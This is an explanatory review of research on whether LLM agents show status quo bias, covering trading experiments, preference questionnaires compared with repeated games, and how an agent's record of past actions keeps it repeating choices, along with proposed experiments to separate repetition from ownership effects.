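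They were not very good at taking profits either. In 43% of 6,400 completed trades, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favor within a day, yet agents lost money on about half of those trades. Positions they held for at least a day also did better than those they closed within an hour, whereas a tendency to hold on to losers would make long-held positions do worse. These results are weak evidence against a disposition effect. An agent may have closed a position before the favorable move, and because the agents traded with borrowed money, the exchange automatically closed some of the worst positions.

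Users' settings and written strategies strongly affected how agents traded. In the first fleet, agents on the lowest activity setting traded in about 1.5% of their decisions, or about 4% when the user wrote a strategy that strongly encouraged trading. In the second fleet, written strategies often overrode the activity setting. This is another reason to include an agent's actual settings and instructions in any questionnaire meant to forecast its trades.

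Barton and colleagues also measured how consistently models choose. They replayed recorded market situations three times each and made the model pick an asset to buy or sell. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in about 90% to 95%. A questionnaire could not reliably predict a single trade by a model that varies this much, but it might still predict the model's average tendency over many trades.

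Holding on to an asset can also be sensible. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of six trading agents, bad headlines did not make the agents sell. Selling would not have helped, because the stocks with bad news later outperformed a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

### The missing exchange test

All the agents in Ouyang and Sui's market started with four shares, as did those in the earlier study. Neither experiment can measure an endowment effect, because neither had a group that started with no shares. No published experiment appears to have given tool-using agents a randomly assigned item and then offered to exchange it, as Knetsch did with mugs and chocolate.

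The closest experiment is in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), which had chatbots play members of small-scale societies, such as the Aché. The researchers showed the chatbot pictures of two foods, told it that it owned one, and asked whether it wanted to swap. The format follows the human experiment, but the aim was to simulate people. The chatbot also had no account or inventory, so its answer had no effect on anything it would later use.

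Agents have traded real goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal*. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the company's employees about what they might sell or want to buy. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

The agents were evidently willing to trade, but we don't know how many deals unbiased agents would have made. Random assignment provided that benchmark in the mug markets, but here the owners chose which items to offer and were already open to parting with them. An agent could also have asked a high price because it was faithfully representing the owner's attachment to the item.

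A direct test could use the accounts from the simulated market. Half the agents would start with eight shares and 44 units of cash, and the other half with no shares and 156 units of cash. At 14 per share, both portfolios are worth 156. The researcher would offer each agent the other portfolio plus a small bonus for swapping, and vary the bonus. Assigning the portfolios at random would balance any preference for shares or cash between the groups. If agents in both groups demanded a substantial bonus, that would show they were reluctant to give up what they had. The price gap in *Sparks of Rationality* was reversed, so if its models traded on the prices they named, both groups would be willing to pay a fee to swap.

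## Preferences measured in advance and behavior in repeated games

None of the trading studies gave its agents a matching questionnaire. One study has compared models' answers with their behavior for social preferences, meaning how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and the environment. When models answered separate questions, they seemed to weigh their own and others' interests equally, but they played games almost entirely for their own benefit. The same researchers also accounted for agents that simply repeat their last action, which matters for status quo bias because such an agent can look attached to what it holds.

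### Fifteen sets of questions and three games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave each model fifteen sets of choice questions, ten established and five new. In a typical question, the model divides tokens between itself and either a passive recipient or an environmental cause.

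The models also played three games with a scripted partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns about 0.53 to 0.98 tokens to the player who gave it, and a separate amount in the same range to the partner. Contributing costs the player something but usually raises the players' combined earnings.
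- In the collective-risk game, contributions help prevent a loss. If the two contributions together miss a threshold, there is a 10% to 90% chance that both players lose between a quarter and all of the tokens they kept that round.
- In the common-pool game, the number is how much effort a player spends on harvesting a shared resource. More total effort lowers the return for both players, and the resource collapses if they take too much.

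Each game lasted one to five rounds. The model knew how many rounds there would be and what rule the partner followed, such as copying the model's previous choice. Before each new round, it saw both players' last choices and their results. Choices also changed an environmental score. The model saw this score, but it never added to anyone's earnings.

Abels and his coauthors fitted one utility function to each model's answers and, separately, to its play in each game. Leaving out inequality and the environment, it is:

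value = (1 − altruism) × own payoff + altruism × partner's payoff

Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.9 to the partner, so the model loses 0.4 by contributing. With an altruism of 0.5, the contribution is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.25 to the model, so it should contribute. With an altruism of 0, the contribution is worth −0.4, so it should keep the token.

### What the answers predicted

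When the models had no instructions about what to value, their answers implied an altruism of about 0.5, but their play implied one close to zero in every game. The answers also implied much more concern for the environment than most of the play did.

Different preferences can lead to the same choices, so the researchers checked whether the gap affected behavior. They used the preference model fitted to the answers to predict play in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three language models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The difference was especially clear for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the predicted split was fairly even but both kept most of the benefit.

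The gap could have come from something other than the switch from answering questions to acting. The partner in the games had tokens of its own and followed a known rule, unlike the passive recipient in the questions. The games also used abstract units instead of named environmental causes. The researchers set reasoning effort to low for the questions but do not state the setting for the games. In the last round of longer games, the language model may also have repeated earlier choices, which a statistical model fitted to one-shot answers can't account for. Analyzing only one-round games would remove this last problem.

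The questions did better at predicting how models respond to instructions. Abels and colleagues wrote 23 personas with defined preferences, such as caring only about other people's payoffs. Personas meant to have an altruism of 0 averaged 0.01 in the answers and 0.05 in the games, and those meant to have an altruism of 1 averaged 0.96 and 0.93. Someone who used the questions to check whether such an instruction had worked would usually have been right about the games, unlike the developer in the earlier agreeableness example.

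There were exceptions, such as the persona that cared only about the environment. Its environmental weight (on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.95 in the answers and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The instructions were explicit and stayed in the prompt in both settings. A change made through training, or an instruction that an agent reads once at the start of a long episode, might not carry over as well.

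These results can't show whether the questions rank models correctly, because the study tested only three models and their altruism was similar, both in their answers and in the games. The study is evidence that a well-established questionnaire can mispredict a model's actions. However, it measured concern for others, not attachment to possessions, and a questionnaire about ownership could predict actions better or worse.

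### From one game to another

Play in one game was more informative about play in another than the answers were. Across the personas, the preferences fitted to one game generally matched those fitted to the other games about as well as the intended preferences did. For the environment and material payoffs, they were a better match than the preferences fitted to the answers.

Part of this agreement comes from the personas. An instruction to care only about others will raise altruism in every game, so the estimates will agree even if the model has no stable preferences of its own. However, the estimates for inequality usually agreed more closely with each other than with the intended values. This suggests that the models departed from their instructions in similar ways across games.

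The researchers then used a model fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without adjusting it. They compared it with a planner that was given the persona's intended preferences and almost always chose the action that best satisfied them. The transferred model usually predicted the agent's choices at least as accurately as the planner did. It was slightly less accurate for Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and for Muse's choices in the public goods game when it had been fitted in the common-pool game. For all three language models, fitting in the collective-risk game gave the best predictions, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others.

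The transferred model also gave higher probabilities than the planner to the choices the agents made, but this result is less impressive because the planner puts nearly all its probability on one action and scores very badly whenever the agent does anything else. The researchers did not run the same test on the questions, so we can't directly compare how accurately answers and games predict choices in a new game.

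Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants to forecast how an agent will manage a portfolio could first have it play a short game of holding and exchanging assets, instead of giving it a questionnaire. Five rounds take far less computation than hundreds. But the game might have to resemble the real job closely. All three games here used the same tokens and the same eleven choices, and the agent knew its partner's rules. Against an unknown partner, an agent has to guess what the partner will do, and a wrong guess could look like selfishness. Each game was also described in only one way, so we don't know how much the results depend on wording.

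### How values become choices

An agent's choices don't depend only on what it values, because it may also judge its options badly or choose out of habit. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated several behavioral tendencies along with the preferences, using the following rule.

1. The rule gives each available action a value, based on its expected results. The agent may consider all the remaining rounds or only the current one.
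2. It multiplies the value by the agent's precision. A precise agent nearly always picks the best action, while an agent with a precision of zero ignores the values.
3. It adds a bonus, *b*, to the score of the action the agent took last time. If *b* is negative, the agent tends to switch instead.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities, in proportion to *e* raised to the power of each score.
5. It allows for lapses, in which the agent picks any action at random.

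Suppose an agent can stay with its current option, worth 0.50, or switch to one worth 0.60. It never lapses, and its precision is 10, so the scores are 5 for staying and 6 for switching. With no repetition bonus, the chance of switching is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. If the agent has a repetition bonus *b* of 2 and chose the current option last time, the score for staying rises to 7. The chance of switching then falls to 27%, although the agent values both options the same as before.

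The bonus can also be expressed as the payment that would offset it. Here that is 2 / 10 = 0.20, so switching would have to be worth 0.70 before the agent was as likely to switch as to stay. One unit of value in this study is 10 tokens, so the bonus is worth 2 tokens to an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

We don't know whether the three models tended to repeat their actions, because the researchers don't report their estimates of the repetition bonus, *b*. Accounting for the behavioral tendencies as a group improved predictions of held-out choices. But the researchers didn't test removing only the repetition bonus, so the improvement isn't evidence that the agents repeated their actions.

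### Repetition or ownership

The repetition bonus complicates any test for status quo bias in agents. Another agent might have no tendency to repeat itself but add a premium, *k*, to the value of whatever it owns. If *k* is 0.20, staying is worth 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 to it. With a precision of 10, the scores are again 7 for staying and 6 for switching, so this agent also switches 27% of the time.

The two agents behave identically whenever *b* equals precision times *k* and the option they hold is always the one they chose last, so no amount of data from such episodes can tell them apart. To distinguish them, researchers have to assign holdings at random, independently of what the agent did before.

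For example, an agent could choose between assets A and B. The researchers would then swap the assets in half the accounts and tell every agent which asset it now holds. The table shows the chance that an agent that first chose A would choose it again, assuming that both assets are equally good, the precision is 10 and there are no lapses.

| Cause of the bias | Still holds A | Holds B after the swap |
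|---|---|---|
| Repetition (*b* = 2) | 88% | 88% |
| Ownership (*k* = 0.2) | 88% | 12% |
| Half of each (*b* = 1, *k* = 0.1) | 88% | 50% |

The cause also matters outside the laboratory. An agent with only an ownership premium would be reluctant to sell shares it inherited from a previous manager. An agent with only a repetition bonus would not be reluctant at first, because it has no earlier action to repeat, but after a few decisions of its own it might keep repeating them. Removing old actions from its context might then help, but would not reduce an ownership premium.

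Repeating an action can change the status quo. If an agent's last action was to sell one share, repeating it means selling another, whereas an ownership premium would make the agent more inclined to keep its remaining shares. Trading records could therefore offer some clues about which tendency is present, although an agent that sells twice may have had a good reason both times.

A one-shot questionnaire can't measure *b* because there is no previous action to repeat, so Abels and colleagues had to leave the term out when they analyzed the models' answers. A vignette about inherited shares might measure an ownership premium perfectly and still fail to predict the behavior of an agent whose inertia comes from repeating its own actions. A questionnaire could detect this inertia only if its prompt included a record of earlier actions.

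### How an agent's record affects its next step

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a record of past actions can keep agents on a failing path. Agents searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as which organization the curator of a certain event had founded. One trail of documents led to the answer and another to a dead end. Before an agent started, the researchers inserted ten earlier search steps into its record. For some agents, these steps followed the trail to the dead end. For others, they covered unrelated documents and were about equally long.

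An agent counted as switching if at least one of its own searches mostly returned documents from the useful trail. With no inserted history, all nine models tested always switched. Eight of the nine switched less often with the dead-end history than with the unrelated history. The rate fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 87% to 23.5% for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected.

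Because the two histories were equally long, context length can't explain the difference. But the agents may have had reasons other than a bias toward repetition to stay on the dead end. Its documents were related to the question, so an agent could have mistaken one for the answer and stopped searching, which counts as not switching. The prompt also told agents to continue the investigation from where they left off, and an agent that obeyed would follow the dead end for longer.

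In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu gave agents a written summary of the same steps and described the work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in switching for any of ten models, and for eight of them they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The content of the record therefore seems to matter more than who did the work. This is closer to repetition than to an effect of ownership, although agents may treat assets differently from search steps.

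Inserted steps are not quite the same as an agent's own, so the researchers also let agents search for themselves while steering the first five result pages toward the dead end. Of the 199 Claude Opus 5 runs that went on to a normal search, 85% switched, about the same rate as with the inserted history. For most other models, many runs ended before a normal search, so their rates are harder to interpret.

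A model's own earlier answer can have a similar effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, showed it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then let it answer again. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it could not.

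The model's choices depended both on what was in the record and on how good the options were, as they do in the rule with a repetition bonus. In an easier task, picking the even one of two numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these wrong answers 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its own visible answers.

### Repeating, alternating and long episodes

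Agents also stick to one option in simple games with many rounds, but the reason isn't always clear. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets 100 times. Each planet yielded gold 25% of the time, and the models saw all their earlier choices and results. With the least random sampling settings, 90% to 97% of runs chose the same planet at least 80% of the time. After finding nothing, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

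They lost nothing by staying, since the planets were equally good. Wang, Ward and Zhang explained the pattern with slow learning and very high precision, but their choice rule had no term that favored repeating a choice. Their estimates of precision were also close to the highest value they allowed, which could mean that the rule was missing something. They suggest adding a repetition term to find out.

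*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) varied repetition directly by giving Gemma 2 models a history of random choices among ten buttons, with the last button repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time and usually favored the button with the best rewards so far. Further training on rewards weakened the smallest model's tendency to repeat. These models are old, but the results suggest that *b* can vary greatly even within one model family.

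Some models alternate between actions instead of repeating them. In *Do Language Models Mix* (2026), models made ten choices in a row between two actions and were told to pick each with a probability of 50%. When they could see their earlier choices, five of the six models switched actions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas random choices would switch half the time. If the models valued both actions equally, those rates correspond to a *b* between −1.4 and −4.6. The instruction to randomize probably caused this, because alternating keeps the totals even. The same model might therefore repeat itself in one task and alternate in another, and a *b* measured in one task would mispredict its behavior in the other.

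We know less about long episodes. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents work out hidden rules, for instance by running breeding experiments on an alien species. The longest runs averaged more than 400 tool calls. One of the two main causes of failure was in-context locking, the researchers' term for agents holding on to the patterns they started with. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures in other long tasks. Agents settled too early on a poor strategy in 38 of them, and in 13 they kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit feedback that they had failed.

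Those counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often agents get stuck overall. An agent may also repeat a failing action because it can't think of a better one. To separate this from a repetition bonus, researchers could stop an episode when the agent is stuck and run the next step many times. The facts and available actions would stay the same, but the record would show either all the repeated attempts or only one. If the agent gets unstuck more often when it sees only one attempt, the repetition in its record is helping to keep it stuck.
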